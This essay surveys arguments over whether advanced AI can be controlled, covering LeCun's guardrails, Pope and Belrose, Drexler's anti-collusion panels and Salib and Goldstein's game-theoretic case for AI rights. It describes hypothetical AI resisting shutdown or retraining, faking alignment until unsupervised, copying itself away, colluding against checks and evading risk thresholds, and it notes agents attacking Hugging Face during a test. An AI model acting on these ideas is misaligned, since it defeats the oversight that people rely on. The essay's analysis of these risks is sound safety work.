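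Cooperation can also be dangerous if it concentrates too much power. The Intelligence Curse argues that plans to centralise AI for safety are the most likely way to bring about the outcome it warns about. It favours technical defences against catastrophe, which it says would give governments less reason to restrict AI and let more people safely have their own.

Other critics doubt such a rush will happen. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* argues that new methods, useful products and widespread adoption arrive at different speeds, so AI will take decades to transform the economy. It also argues that people will mostly stay in control, with AI as a tool. If this is right, people would have much more time to notice mistakes and pass laws. But slow adoption doesn't rule out gradual disempowerment, which could take decades and still be permanent.

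### What figures about delegation can show

AI companies already delegate a lot of their work to AI. In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers reviewed and accepted. OpenAI's figures for the research tasks its agents finish without help are further evidence of this delegation.

These figures measure how much work AI systems do, which is weak evidence of who is in charge. Someone can delegate nearly all the work and keep all the authority, as a minister does when civil servants draft her letters. People can also keep formal authority after losing real control. Every act of the British Parliament needs the monarch's assent, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. If a company's managers approved every decision its AI made, they might have real control or only formal authority.

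Cotra asks a more informative question, which is what would happen if agents replaced all the humans in AI research. She thinks the agents would probably get stuck and progress would stop within weeks, which suggests that people are still indispensable. She isn't sure, though, and she expects that nobody will notice exactly when this changes, because no company would hand its research to agents that could only just manage it.

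Companies' own reports often leave out the details readers need to judge how much supervision AI agents had. Normal Tech examined Google's account of agents that wrote an operating system over a long run. The account doesn't make clear whether any agent asked a human for help, or whether staff had to approve, fix or restart anything by hand.

Human oversight may weaken before anyone deliberately gives up authority. In Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, the MIT economist Christian Catalini discusses how people keep delegating more work to agents, while the human capacity to verify it stays limited. Engineers who review ten changes a day can understand each one, but if they have to review a thousand, their approval starts to become a formality.

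More useful figures would include how often people overrule an AI system, how often they are right to do so, and how long an organisation could operate with the system switched off. Clark (2026) says in *Import AI 443* that measurement of automated AI research is still very early, and suggests that governments may eventually have to force companies to disclose more about it.

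## The reply that people can design and control these systems

People who think advanced AI can be safe usually base their argument on the choices people make about how to use it. Most of them accept that AI agents will think differently from us and outperform us at many tasks, but deny that this makes the agents dangerous. For example, an engineer who approves a thousand changes a day from AI agents without understanding them has lost some control over her company's software, but the company chose to give its agents that much work and could have chosen differently.

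Carlsmith grants that our position differs from that of chimpanzees in an important way. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, and they might be in a much better position today if they had spent a million years breeding our ancestors for gentleness. People can steer much of the process that produces an AI system. Developers choose what a model learns from and which behaviour to reward. They decide whether it can browse the internet, spend money or remember earlier work, and they can test it for months before anyone else uses it.

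Carlsmith adds that this control may not be adequate, and he finds the comparison between evolution and machine learning sobering. Stuart Russell described part of the problem in testimony in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023). AI researchers used to build systems from carefully designed parts, as aeronautical engineers do, and they could usually predict whether a change would help. With deep learning they choose only how to train a network, which gives them much less control than choosing its parts would. Their position is like that of parents, who choose a child's school and books but are often surprised by the adult the child becomes.

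### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *Enlightenment Now* (2018) that people who fear superintelligent machines confuse intelligence with motivation. In his view, humans have both intelligence and a desire to dominate because we evolved by competing with one another, but engineers have no reason to build that desire into a machine.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, made much the same point in a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. LeCun also often mentions orangutans, which are very intelligent but mostly solitary and show little interest in ruling others.

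Pinker and LeCun are right that intelligence doesn't have to come with a drive to dominate. Bostrom would agree, since his orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals. But he worries that a machine could seek power as a means to some harmless-sounding end.

Russell put this to LeCun in a public exchange on Facebook in 2019. He described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. If a person might switch the robot off, and the robot can press a button that disables that person first, its best plan includes pressing the button. The robot doesn't need a survival instinct or hatred of people to do this. LeCun replied that the robot would have no reason to resist once it had delivered the coffee, and that only a very stupid engineer would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards. He added that engineers could introduce more safeguards whenever the machine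 did something unexpected, much as governments pass laws to change how people behave.

LeCun's reply therefore relies on good safeguards as well as the absence of an instinct. The disagreement is about whether engineers will know which safeguards to include, and whether they will have time to add the ones they forgot.

Pinker also finds it absurd that people could be clever enough to build a superintelligent machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. That would be absurd if they had enough time and could trust the tests, but sensible people could still give control to a dangerous machine if they were racing a competitor, or if it passed every test they could think of.

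### LeCun's guardrails

LeCun has proposed a design that would make safeguards part of how a machine thinks. He set out the basic architecture in a 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. Before acting, the machine uses a model of the world to predict what each possible plan would lead to. It then adds up the costs of the predicted results and carries out the cheapest plan. Engineers fix some of these costs permanently, so the machine can't learn to ignore them. In simplified form:

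cost of a plan = cost of doing the task badly + penalties for breaking guardrails

Suppose a kitchen robot assigns a penalty of 1 to each minute of delay and a penalty of 1,000 to knocking someone over. Pushing through a crowded kitchen takes two minutes and has a 10% chance of knocking someone over, so its expected penalty is 2 + 100 = 102. Waiting for people to move takes five minutes, for a penalty of 5, so the robot waits.

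This has an advantage over a chatbot. Training only makes a chatbot tend to behave well, and a cleverly written request can sometimes undo that, whereas LeCun's machine would check every plan against its guardrails, whatever the user asked for. But suppose the robot could also lock everyone out of the kitchen and finish in three minutes. If nobody had thought to penalise that, the plan would have a cost of 3 and the robot would choose it. A more capable planner would find more of these gaps. The guardrails also depend on the world model, because the robot can't avoid a harm that it fails to predict or recognise.

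LeCun expects engineers to close the gaps gradually, and he compares the task to making jet engines reliable, which took decades. The comparison is reasonable for kitchen robots, but engineers made jet engines reliable partly by investigating crashes, none of which threatened everyone at once.

### "AI is easy to control"

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose made a more technical case in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, where they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. They compare training a model with raising a child. Parents and teachers can influence a child's brain only from outside, by setting an example and by rewarding or punishing behaviour, yet most children grow up to be reasonably kind. Developers can read and change every connection in an artificial network, and the training algorithm calculates which changes would improve the network's behaviour. Belrose had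 introduced this "white box argument" a few months earlier in *AI pause will likely backfire*.

Developers can also control everything a model sees, erase its memory and repeat an experiment as often as they like. Psychologists can't do that, because people remember the first experiment. Pope and Belrose think training would tend to remove a secret plan to kill people, because the algorithm would gradually repurpose the parts of the network used for plotting to do something useful.

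They also count jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its developer's rules, as evidence that people can control AI. A jailbreak does show a person making a model do what that person wants. That is mildly reassuring about the risk of rogue AI, but not at all about the risk of criminals using AI.

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, replied in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. He agrees that developers can see and adjust every number in a network, but points out that this explains little. It might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why a model answers "apple" instead of "banana", whereas an aeroplane's designers could probably explain quite quickly why it tends to pitch left in thin air. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* also treats access to the weights as a reason for hope, but says slow progress in understanding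 them undermines that hope. Biologists were in a similar position when they finished reading the human genome, and still don't know what much of it does.

Pope and Belrose could answer that the training algorithm works even if nobody understands the network. That is true, but the algorithm corrects only what affects the score. It would remove a secret plan that wasted capacity, and might keep one that helped the model score well.

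Byrnes objects more broadly that the essay's evidence comes from language models and might not apply to other designs. He has in mind systems that keep learning while they work, as brains do. Someone lying in bed can have a new idea about physics, so controlling what such a mind sees doesn't control what it thinks. Someone can also keep a secret desire for years without the brain's learning erasing it. And if a system changes with everything it does, we may learn little from testing it today about how it will behave next year.

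In the comments on Byrnes's post, a commenter who appears to be Belrose denies that the argument depends on language models, and says developers could let a system learn for a while in many different environments and see how it changes. Another commenter says that someone who had studied his mind for a year could still predict him after he read the morning paper. Byrnes answers that the better comparison is how a person's values change over years.

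Both sides have a point, but training has changed since 2023, when Pope and Belrose were writing about models that mostly learned to predict human text, with some adjustment afterwards. Reinforcement learning now plays a much bigger part. The optimistic Knight First Amendment Institute essay says that designing a system to optimise a single objective over the long term is especially likely to produce misalignment, although it predicts that such agents would be more useless than dangerous in the real world.

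### Carrying control over to smarter systems

Most of the evidence for control comes from systems that people can still supervise. Pope and Belrose expect it to apply to more capable systems too, because each generation of controllable AI can help people control the next. In principle, this could continue indefinitely, even to very high levels of capability.

A commenter on Byrnes's post accepts the argument if each generation really can align its successor. But people might only manage to get useful work out of a system while preventing it from doing serious damage, which is weaker than aligning it. (Some researchers now specialise in containing AI systems they don't trust.) This approach could fail with later generations. If every system smarter than a human only pretends to be aligned, and acts against people once it is doing work they can't check, the approach would appear to succeed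 for several generations and then fail when failure would do the most damage.

Even small risks of failure would add up. If each generation had a 99% chance of aligning the next, and nobody could repair a failure, the chance that the next twenty generations would all be aligned would be 0.99²⁰, or about 82%.

The commenter is quite hopeful that roughly human-level systems could speed up safety research, but still puts the chance of a catastrophe from such systems at around 15% on the default path, because companies would want to run huge numbers of them at high speed. Another commenter worries that faster safety research won't help if other AI systems speed up dangerous research just as much.

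### Limiting power instead of intelligence

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put much less faith in alignment. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and argue that people can decide how much of it to give a capable system.

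People who give this reply prefer methods that engineers already use, such as giving each program only the access it needs, stopping it automatically when something looks wrong, and making its actions reversible. For example, a company could let an agent prepare payments but not add new recipients, and hold each payment for a day in case someone objects. They don't propose that a person approve every action, because the approvals would become a formality or a less careful competitor would win. Under their approach, people would spend more of their working lives specifying and supervising what machines do, as many factory workers already do.

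People would also weed out bad systems through experience. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine telling a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it stole them or ignored the traffic, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Self-driving cars have taken more than two decades to develop because mistakes on real roads can do so much harm. Waymo, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as the most cautious of four companies, became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Four companies are a small sample, but the pattern suggests that carelessness can hurt a company's business when regulators can revoke its licence.

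However, they leave out military AI, where people may be least willing to limit a system's power. Their sequence of tests also assumes that a system can't do much harm before someone trusts it with an important job, but the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were still taking part in a test. A system that understood the sequence could also behave well at every stage until it had enough power to stop doing so.

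Narayanan and Kapoor call this kind of deception "a mere engineering problem". Developers can look inside the system, use other AI to catch it lying, and protect banks and power grids so that one failure does limited damage. These are good defences, but the first depends on developers understanding what they see, a difficulty Pope and Belrose also face.

Their optimism also depends on a prediction about ability. They doubt that AI will be meaningfully more capable than people working with AI, outside a few areas such as chess where speed matters a great deal. They expect trained people to stay about as good as AI at forecasting elections and at persuading others to act against their own interests. They argue that tests in which a chatbot persuades someone to give to charity don't settle this, because people often give willingly. If the prediction is wrong, an agent might persuade the people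 who are supposed to limit its access to expand it instead.

They regard catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that research might show the true risk to be zero. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Astronomers took that chance seriously enough to keep watching, and later measurements effectively ruled out an impact. AI researchers have no comparable way to settle their question before the systems exist.

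### Tools instead of agents

If agents are the main danger, developers could try to do without them. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, develops this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expects superhuman abilities to come from many separate services, each with a limited task and limited resources. One might design bridges, another look for weaknesses in the designs and another estimate the costs, while people choose which bridge to build. AI research could also become a collection of services, so AI could speed up its own development without any one system having plans for the world. When someone needed a new ability, existing services would help create a new service for it, so nobody would have to build a single mind that could do everything.

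The usual objection is that agents are more profitable. In a 2016 essay, the writer Gwern Branwen argued that a system that trades shares itself will beat one that has to wait for a human to approve its advice. An agent can also learn faster because it chooses what to try next. Companies seem to want agents, since they started with chatbots and quickly moved to systems that act. Services could also turn into something like an agent if people connected a planner, a buyer and a tester and stopped checking what passed between them.

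Yoshua Bengio, another founder of deep learning, wrote in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023) that the safest AI he could imagine would have no agency, only a scientific understanding of the world. In 2025 he and his colleagues turned this into a research proposal for a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One would generate theories to explain what people have observed, and the other would answer questions by weighing the plausible theories. It would express doubt when the theories conflicted, and it wouldn't choose its answers for their effect on anyone. An agent might exaggerate the danger of a dam collapsing to get money for repairs, but a Scientist AI would only estimate the probability of a collapse.

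Bengio and colleagues also suggest using it to supervise agents. It would estimate the chance that an agent's next action would cause serious harm, and block the action if that chance was above a set limit. The limit would have to be extremely low. If it was one in ten million and agents took a million actions a day, even perfect estimates would only guarantee that the chance of serious harm was at most 10% a day. The real chance would be much lower if most actions were harmless, but an agent looking for ways around the limit might choose many actions with risks just below it.

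A system that only answers questions is also easy to turn into an agent. Someone could ask which action would be most likely to make them rich, carry it out, report what happened and ask again. A short program could do this automatically. Bengio noted in 2023 that Auto-GPT had already made language models pursue goals in roughly this way. He therefore wanted governments to ban powerful autonomous systems, and suggested that the ban might apply to those more capable than GPT-4. AI companies now sell agents far more capable than GPT-4, so avoiding agents altogether would mean withdrawing products that people already use.

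### Checkpoints along the way

Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer that nobody can tamper with is "don't build one." *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a short version of the checkpoints argument, that people will have many chances to stop a catastrophe. They could refuse to build a superintelligent system, keep control of its resources, avoid automating the whole economy, deny it access to weapons of mass destruction, or shut it down.

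They take some of these checkpoints from a 2023 article by Blake Richards and colleagues, who argued that a superintelligent system's dependence on human labour would give it a reason to preserve us, as we have a reason to preserve the plants that make our oxygen. Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice that AI was exterminating them and turn the computers off. (He has since said that AI does pose an existential risk, mainly through malicious use.)

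The argument is attractive because several mediocre safeguards can be very reliable together. If each of five checkpoints had a 90% chance of stopping a disaster, and they failed independently, all five would fail only once in 100,000 times. But a system that concealed its goals, or a race that everyone was afraid of losing, could make all five fail at once. If there was a 5% chance of that happening, the overall risk would be about 5%, however many similar checkpoints people added.

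Swoboda and colleagues have little hope for the checkpoints after superintelligence. A superintelligent system could make money on financial markets, manipulate people and hack into weapons facilities without anyone granting it access. It could copy itself to other places before anyone tried to turn it off, or become so deeply embedded in power grids and banks that turning it off would do enormous damage.

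These are serious problems, but they follow partly from how Swoboda and colleagues define a superintelligent system. Their definition requires it to greatly exceed humans in virtually every domain, including persuasion and planning, so it would be able to get past human guards. Less capable systems would find that harder, and their need for human labour could be a useful checkpoint for years.

They find the checkpoint before superintelligence more promising. But using it would require people to recognise a dangerous system before they finished building it, and then cooperate to stop everyone from building one. New abilities have often surprised developers, and methods for looking inside models can produce convincing but false explanations. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined. Companies have since paused some of their own training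 after incidents, which is more encouraging, but the checkpoint would require an agreement to stop before an incident happened.

A related argument holds that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings such as greed and carelessness, so we should work on correcting those failings. Swoboda and colleagues agree that this would prevent a lot of harm, but they argue that the claim becomes trivial if every possible disaster counts as a human failing. They also point out that humanity may get only one chance to respond correctly to superintelligent AI.

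People would get a second chance to control these systems only if small failures came before large ones and resembled them. A system that behaves well only because it is still too weak to overpower people would not produce those small failures first.

### Amodei's middle view

Dario Amodei thinks the danger is real but not inevitable. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he rejects both the idea that AI systems will simply do as people tell them and the idea that training must produce agents that seek power. He thinks pessimists mistake a plausible story about instrumental convergence for a proof. In his experience, models pick up various humanlike traits from human writing and don't relentlessly pursue one goal.

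He still worries that, among so many strange traits, some might be persistent and destructive. A model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, or decide that humans deserve extinction because of how they treat animals. He wants developers to train models on a written description of good character, study their internals, monitor them and publish the problems they find. He also wants laws, starting with transparency requirements.

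In January he thought it unrealistic to stop the technology or slow it substantially. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he was calling for a more deliberate pace. The essay proposes outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

Amodei runs a company that profits from building these systems, so he has an interest in believing that careful companies can build them safely. He may still be right, and he has seen far more of how models behave than most of his critics. His position is weak because "not inevitable" is compatible with almost any probability of catastrophe. Someone who thought the chance was 40% could agree with nearly everything in his January essay and still conclude that companies should stop building these systems.

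Slowing down could also have drawbacks. In *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose argued that a pause would force safety researchers to work on outdated models and push research underground or into countries with looser rules. A pause might also make later progress more sudden. Her argument is strongest against a pause that only some countries observe, and weaker against the global cooperation that Amodei wants, if anyone can achieve it.

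### One careless builder

Even a reliable way of building safe AI would help only if people used it. Byrnes grants Pope and Belrose, for the sake of argument, that the technical problem is easy to solve, and still thinks a takeover is likely. Someone who badly wants to win a war or get rich may decide that the best way is to build an AI system that pursues the same goal just as hard. Others may trust a safeguard that doesn't work, want to see what happens, or think it wrong to create minds that exist only to obey.

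If a hundred developers each had a 99% chance of using the safe method properly, and their choices were independent, the chance that all of them would do so would be about 37%. Bengio worries about people who would build a dangerous system on purpose. He points out that building a nuclear bomb takes huge amounts of money and expertise, whereas following a published recipe for a rogue AI might eventually take only cheap hardware.

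One careless builder could cause a catastrophe only if everyone else failed to stop the resulting system. Byrnes thinks this depends on regulation and on whether attack is easier than defence, and he admits there is a lot of uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor are more hopeful because defenders can use AI too. Google, for example, has used language models to find security flaws in open-source software so people can fix them before criminals find them. This works well for software, which people can often repair in days, but it would be much harder to protect eight billion people from a new virus.

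## The reply that many AI systems can be kept in check by rivalry, trade and law

Some people hope that AI systems can keep one another in check, and Google's use of AI to find security flaws before criminals do is a small example. On this view, large numbers make AI safer. A superhuman AI with no equals could do as it liked, but one among thousands would have rivals that could report it, outcompete it or fight back.

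Human institutions already work this way. Nobody knows how to make every accountant honest, so companies pay other accountants to check the books, and investors, journalists and tax inspectors have their own reasons to look for fraud. If AI systems had similar reasons to watch each other, people could tolerate some systems having the wrong goals.

### Drexler's conditions

Rivals protect people only if they don't join forces. Eric Drexler dealt with this problem in *Reframing Superintelligence* and returned to it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, which asks what would make collusion a losing strategy "for even the most self-interested superintelligent AI". He has in mind systems that answer questions. Some propose answers and others look for errors and lies, so collusion would mean that the critics knowingly let a lie through. He lists conditions that make this easier or harder:

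| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| few systems need to take part | many systems need to take part |
| it can succeed even if some systems refuse | a single refusal ruins it |
| the systems have similar histories and goals | their histories differ and their goals conflict |
| any system can communicate with any other | information flows only through a few narrow channels |
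| they deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do | each makes a single decision and sees little of what the others do |
| they all know that these circumstances hold | they don't share that knowledge |

Suppose a government wants to know whether a new AI system's design is safe. Several models from different developers assess it, and twenty others earn rewards for finding mistakes. Each critic sees only the documents it needs and remembers nothing of earlier questions. A model trying to get a dangerous design approved would have to assume that all twenty critics shared its goal, without being able to ask them.

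If each of the twenty critics had a 20% chance of exposing the lie and decided independently, the lie would go unexposed only about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰). If the critics were copies of one model that always decided alike, it would go unexposed 80% of the time, however many copies there were.

Drexler points out that developers would want most of these conditions anyway, because varied proposals and independent criticism produce better answers. He claims only that some arrangements would prevent collusion, so an example of one that fails doesn't refute him. In 2022 he complained that after seven years he still hadn't seen an explicit argument that superintelligent systems would reliably collude, although many researchers had dismissed his approach on that assumption.

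But Drexler's conditions describe a carefully designed panel, and AI agents in the economy work under nearly the opposite conditions. They can communicate over the internet and deal with each other repeatedly, and many run on models from a handful of companies. A lie to the panel fails if one critic speaks up, whereas a takeover wouldn't need every system to join in. Drexler gives good reasons to build AI systems that check each other, but much less reason to expect safety from a large population that nobody designed.

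### Why rivals might cooperate

Copies of one model can cooperate most easily. Given the same problem, two copies will often reach the same answer, so each can predict the other without communicating. Models from different companies have less in common, but they learn from much of the same human writing through similar methods. They might also share an interest in escaping human limits, since even two systems with completely different goals could both achieve more if nobody could switch them off. Agents have already worked together in ways their developers never intended, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

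Yudkowsky thinks it would be hubris to expect twenty minds much smarter than us to turn against each other when they could all do better by cooperating. Suppose two AI systems each value running the world at 100 and being shut down at 0. If they were certain to overpower humanity together and then tossed a coin for control, the plot would be worth 50 to each. To get one system to betray the other, people would have to offer it a reward worth more than 50. Systems with different goals would still have reason to plot together, unless their goals were so nearly opposite that each would rather be shut down than risk the other's victory.

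If the plot had only a one-in-ten chance of success, it would be worth just 5 to each system, and a fairly small reward for informing would outweigh that. Drexler's conditions are meant to keep that chance low. Yudkowsky answers that very intelligent systems could work out how the others reason and cooperate with those they expected to cooperate in return. He argues that people couldn't join such a pact because they don't understand AI systems well enough, and that if they did, they could strike a deal with a single system and wouldn't need rivals.

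Yudkowsky and Drexler disagree less about weaker systems. Yudkowsky accepts that people might keep these from cooperating, but asks what they could do to stop someone from building a stronger system six months later. Drexler would use the weaker systems to design and build defences before stronger ones arrive. This plan could work, but only if the people building the defences stay ahead of anyone building something more dangerous.

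Rivalry can also be dangerous when it does keep AI systems in check. *Singularity Principles* argues that superintelligent systems might reasonably fear attacks from each other, especially if an advance was about to give one of them a brief advantage. They might then strike first and put their own safety ahead of human needs.

Rivalry between strong countries has protected some weak ones but not others. Siam, now Thailand, stayed independent in the nineteenth century partly because Britain and France each preferred a buffer to a shared border. Russia, Prussia and Austria distrusted one another, but they took all of Poland's land in three partitions between 1772 and 1795 (Austria took no part in the second), and Poland did not regain independence until 1918.

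### Living under a shared law

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson compares living among robots vastly more capable than us to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to sell, so they mostly need the locals to respect their property. They can live comfortably among people with a different religion and different tastes. If the robots keep the peace with us through the same law they use among themselves, Hanson expects humans to have "a long and prosperous future", with a comfortable if not central place in a very rich universe. He would therefore put more effort into good law than into giving robots the right values.

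An important condition is that the same law protects both humans and AI systems. An AI system that owned factories would want courts to protect them. If those courts allowed it to rob humans, other AI systems might wonder whether they could be robbed too.

Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded a company that aims to automate work, takes a similar view in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024). He expects some AI agents to have their own goals and to seek independence, perhaps by escaping onto other computers. Control researchers try to prevent this, but Barnett suggests giving such agents legal freedoms so that they have less reason to deceive us. They could then say what they wanted and offer something in return. *Beyond Control* also warns that a strategy based only on guardrails, alignment and duties may be dangerously unstable.

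Some people who favour this approach don't expect humans to stay in charge. They would accept a peaceful decline in which humanity loses most of its share of wealth and influence but keeps its legal rights. If that loss were permanent, it would still be disempowerment, so they are promising less than people who think we can control AI.

People would be much better off if the world economy wanted, above all, to please them than if they had to trade with it. This objection isn't a reason to reject law as a fallback, because people will need some other protection if developers fail to give AI systems the right values. It is harder to say whether an AI system that could do better by fighting would choose to trade.

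### Why both sides attack

Law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein use game theory to answer this in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They consider AI systems that are partly misaligned, can reason about what people will do, and have moderate power. Such a system has some chance of escaping human control but would risk a lot in an all-out fight.

Under present law an AI system is property, and its owner may delete or retrain it at any time. The owner has good reason to, because a system whose goals overlap with the owner's by 40% is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. The AI system expects this and has reason to resist. If it does, the police and perhaps the army will help the owner. The owner gets the benefit of replacing the system, but everyone else shares the risk that it will retaliate.

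Salib and Goldstein reduce the situation to two players with two choices each. "Attack" includes anything that stops the other side from pursuing its goals, so for humans it covers retraining and shutdown. The first number in each cell is the AI's payoff and the second is humanity's:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

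If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. It does better by attacking in both cases, and so do humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leads to a result that is worse for both.

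Only the ranking of the numbers matters. Salib and Goldstein assume that attacking first brings an advantage and that a war in which both sides attack destroys the most. They acknowledge that other games might fit, and say they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

*From Conflict to Coexistence* praises Salib and Goldstein's proposal but objects that their model, with a single AGI and a unified humanity, is too simple. Salib and Goldstein had already argued that copies with identical goals might act as one decision-maker, and that the first AGI might crowd out investment in others. If they are right, their model is more realistic than the objection suggests, but the varied rival systems Drexler describes would not exist just when people needed them.

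Threatening to punish the AI wouldn't help, because it already expects to be shut down. A right not to be deleted might help a little. In one version of the game, the AI gets 1,500 for obeying people who still exploit it, and humans get 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 from a war, so there is peace.

But this peace is fragile. Suppose a successful one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. The AI would obey only if it got more than 1,000, which leaves humans with less than 2,999. Humans could get 3,000 by leaving the AI alone, so they would no longer choose this arrangement. But if they left it alone, the AI would attack. Honouring the right also leaves humans worse off each time, so the AI would have reason to doubt that they will honour it.

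### How contracts change the game

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. They note in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI that corporations and states, which aren't human, already have such rights.

A treaty between humans and AI systems not to destroy each other wouldn't work, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. Small bargains are easier to enforce. For example, an AI system might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. An ordinary sale shows why both sides gain. Suppose a seller has something worth 1 to her and 6 to the buyer. If he pays her 3, she is better off by 2 and he is better off by 3. A court makes the sale possible by penalising anyone who takes the goods without paying, or the money without delivering.

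Each side gains only 3 from a trade, compared with 5,000 from a successful attack, but they can trade repeatedly, while a decisive attack happens only once. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001. If both expect to keep trading for long enough, neither gains by attacking the other.

This argument depends on how long trade is likely to last. Salib and Goldstein leave out the possibility that agents value later gains less than present ones, and say that including it would generally just mean that more trades are needed. But trade may end before there are enough of them. Suppose that after each trade there is a 0.1% chance that dealings end for some unrelated reason. The two sides can then expect 1,000 trades, worth 3,000 in total, so an attack worth 5,000 is more tempting however patient they are. Trade is worth more than attack in this model only if the chance of a breakdown is below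 0.06% per trade. A chance that low may be realistic if the two sides trade many times a day, but is less so if either expects to become much stronger soon.

The model also fixes an attacker's total payoff at 5,000, no matter how long it traded before attacking. A real AI system could keep its earnings from trade, use them to become stronger, and attack later.

Even in the best case, contracts don't guarantee peace, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. Suppose a long period of trade would be worth 6,000 to each side. Trading is then the better choice only if the other side is more than 50% likely to be peaceful. If trade were worth 10,000, a 17% chance of peace would be enough. Salib and Goldstein think granting AIs rights would help here too, by signaling that humans intend to cooperate.

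This proposal is in some tension with Drexler's. Salib and Goldstein rely on repeated dealings to build trust between humans and AI systems, but such dealings would also help AI systems trust each other. AI systems that had traded honestly for years would be good at keeping agreements, including agreements against us.

### When wages don't cover food

Peace through trade lasts only while people have something to sell. They could sell land and other resources, but only once. For a while they could also sell work that they do better than machines, such as folding laundry, an example from Salib and Goldstein. Salib and Goldstein expect AI eventually to become more efficient at every task it values. After that, their argument depends on comparative advantage, which people have in a task if they give up less other work to do it than AI would.

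Their example is a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of legal work. An accountant needs an hour and charges $300. The lawyer is better at both jobs, yet she saves $200 by hiring the accountant.

The same can be true of people and machines. Suppose an AI system earns $1,000 from each hour of computing time it spends on research. In that hour it could instead direct robots to repair ten servers, while a person could repair only one. Each repair it makes itself costs it $100 in lost research income, so it gains by paying a person anything less than $100 an hour to repair servers.

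Now suppose that computing becomes so plentiful that an extra hour of it is worth only $10. The person works as well as before, but the AI system can now repair a server at a cost of $1, so it won't pay her more than $1 an hour. If food, heating and shelter cost her $5 for every hour she works, she can't live on her wages. Her comparative advantage in repairs still guarantees that some wage would benefit both sides, but it doesn't guarantee that this wage will cover her living costs.

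Cheap computing could also make food cheaper, so the result depends on whether wages or food prices fall faster. But food takes land and energy, which AI systems might also use. Barnett hopes for trade with AI systems, but he argued in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025) that wages could fall below what people need to live. In the economist Pascual Restrepo's model in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of total income falls towards zero as computing power grows. Wages could still be good if computing power stayed scarce.

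Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this weakness. If energy is what limits an AI system, they write, it has an incentive to take the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". If chips are the limit, people are much safer, because they don't need AI chips to live and the AI system can pay them in energy. Salib and Goldstein hope that a powerful AI system would help to build fusion reactors and end the energy shortage. It might, but human survival would still depend on which resource happened to be scarce.

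They also make a more optimistic economic argument. As machines make some goods very cheap, those goods may take up a smaller share of the economy, as farming did when farms became more productive, and the work that only people can do may take up a larger share. They cite a survey by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, who report that most economists think labour and capital complement each other, so that workers gain from having more machines. This is good evidence about past machines, but those all needed people to run them, so it is of little use for predicting the effects of machines that could do every job.

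Horses are a less comforting precedent. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 and only about 3 million by 1960. The animals could still do the same work, but once tractors and lorries were cheap, few farmers wanted to pay for animal feed.

Low wages would also give AI systems less reason to keep the peace. In the server example, an AI system has a reason to keep people alive and cooperative if it could save up to $100 on each repair, but very little reason if it could save at most $1. If each trade in Salib and Goldstein's game were worth 0.1 instead of 3, it would take 50,000 trades to match the value of an attack.

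### Property without power

Hanson's retirement plan doesn't depend on human labour being valuable, because people could live on income from shares and land, which horses never owned. But property rights need enforcing, and in the future Hanson imagines, AI systems would be much stronger than people.

A stronger side has a reason to respect a weaker one because fighting destroys resources. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy 20% of all resources and that each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful division that gives them more than that. But the weaker side's terms get worse as the other side gets stronger. If AI systems had a 95% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 2% of resources, they could expect about 93% from fighting. Humans could keep at most about 7% in any deal that AI systems preferred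 to war. That might be plenty in a vastly richer world, but the human share would shrink further as the AI systems' chance of winning approached certainty.

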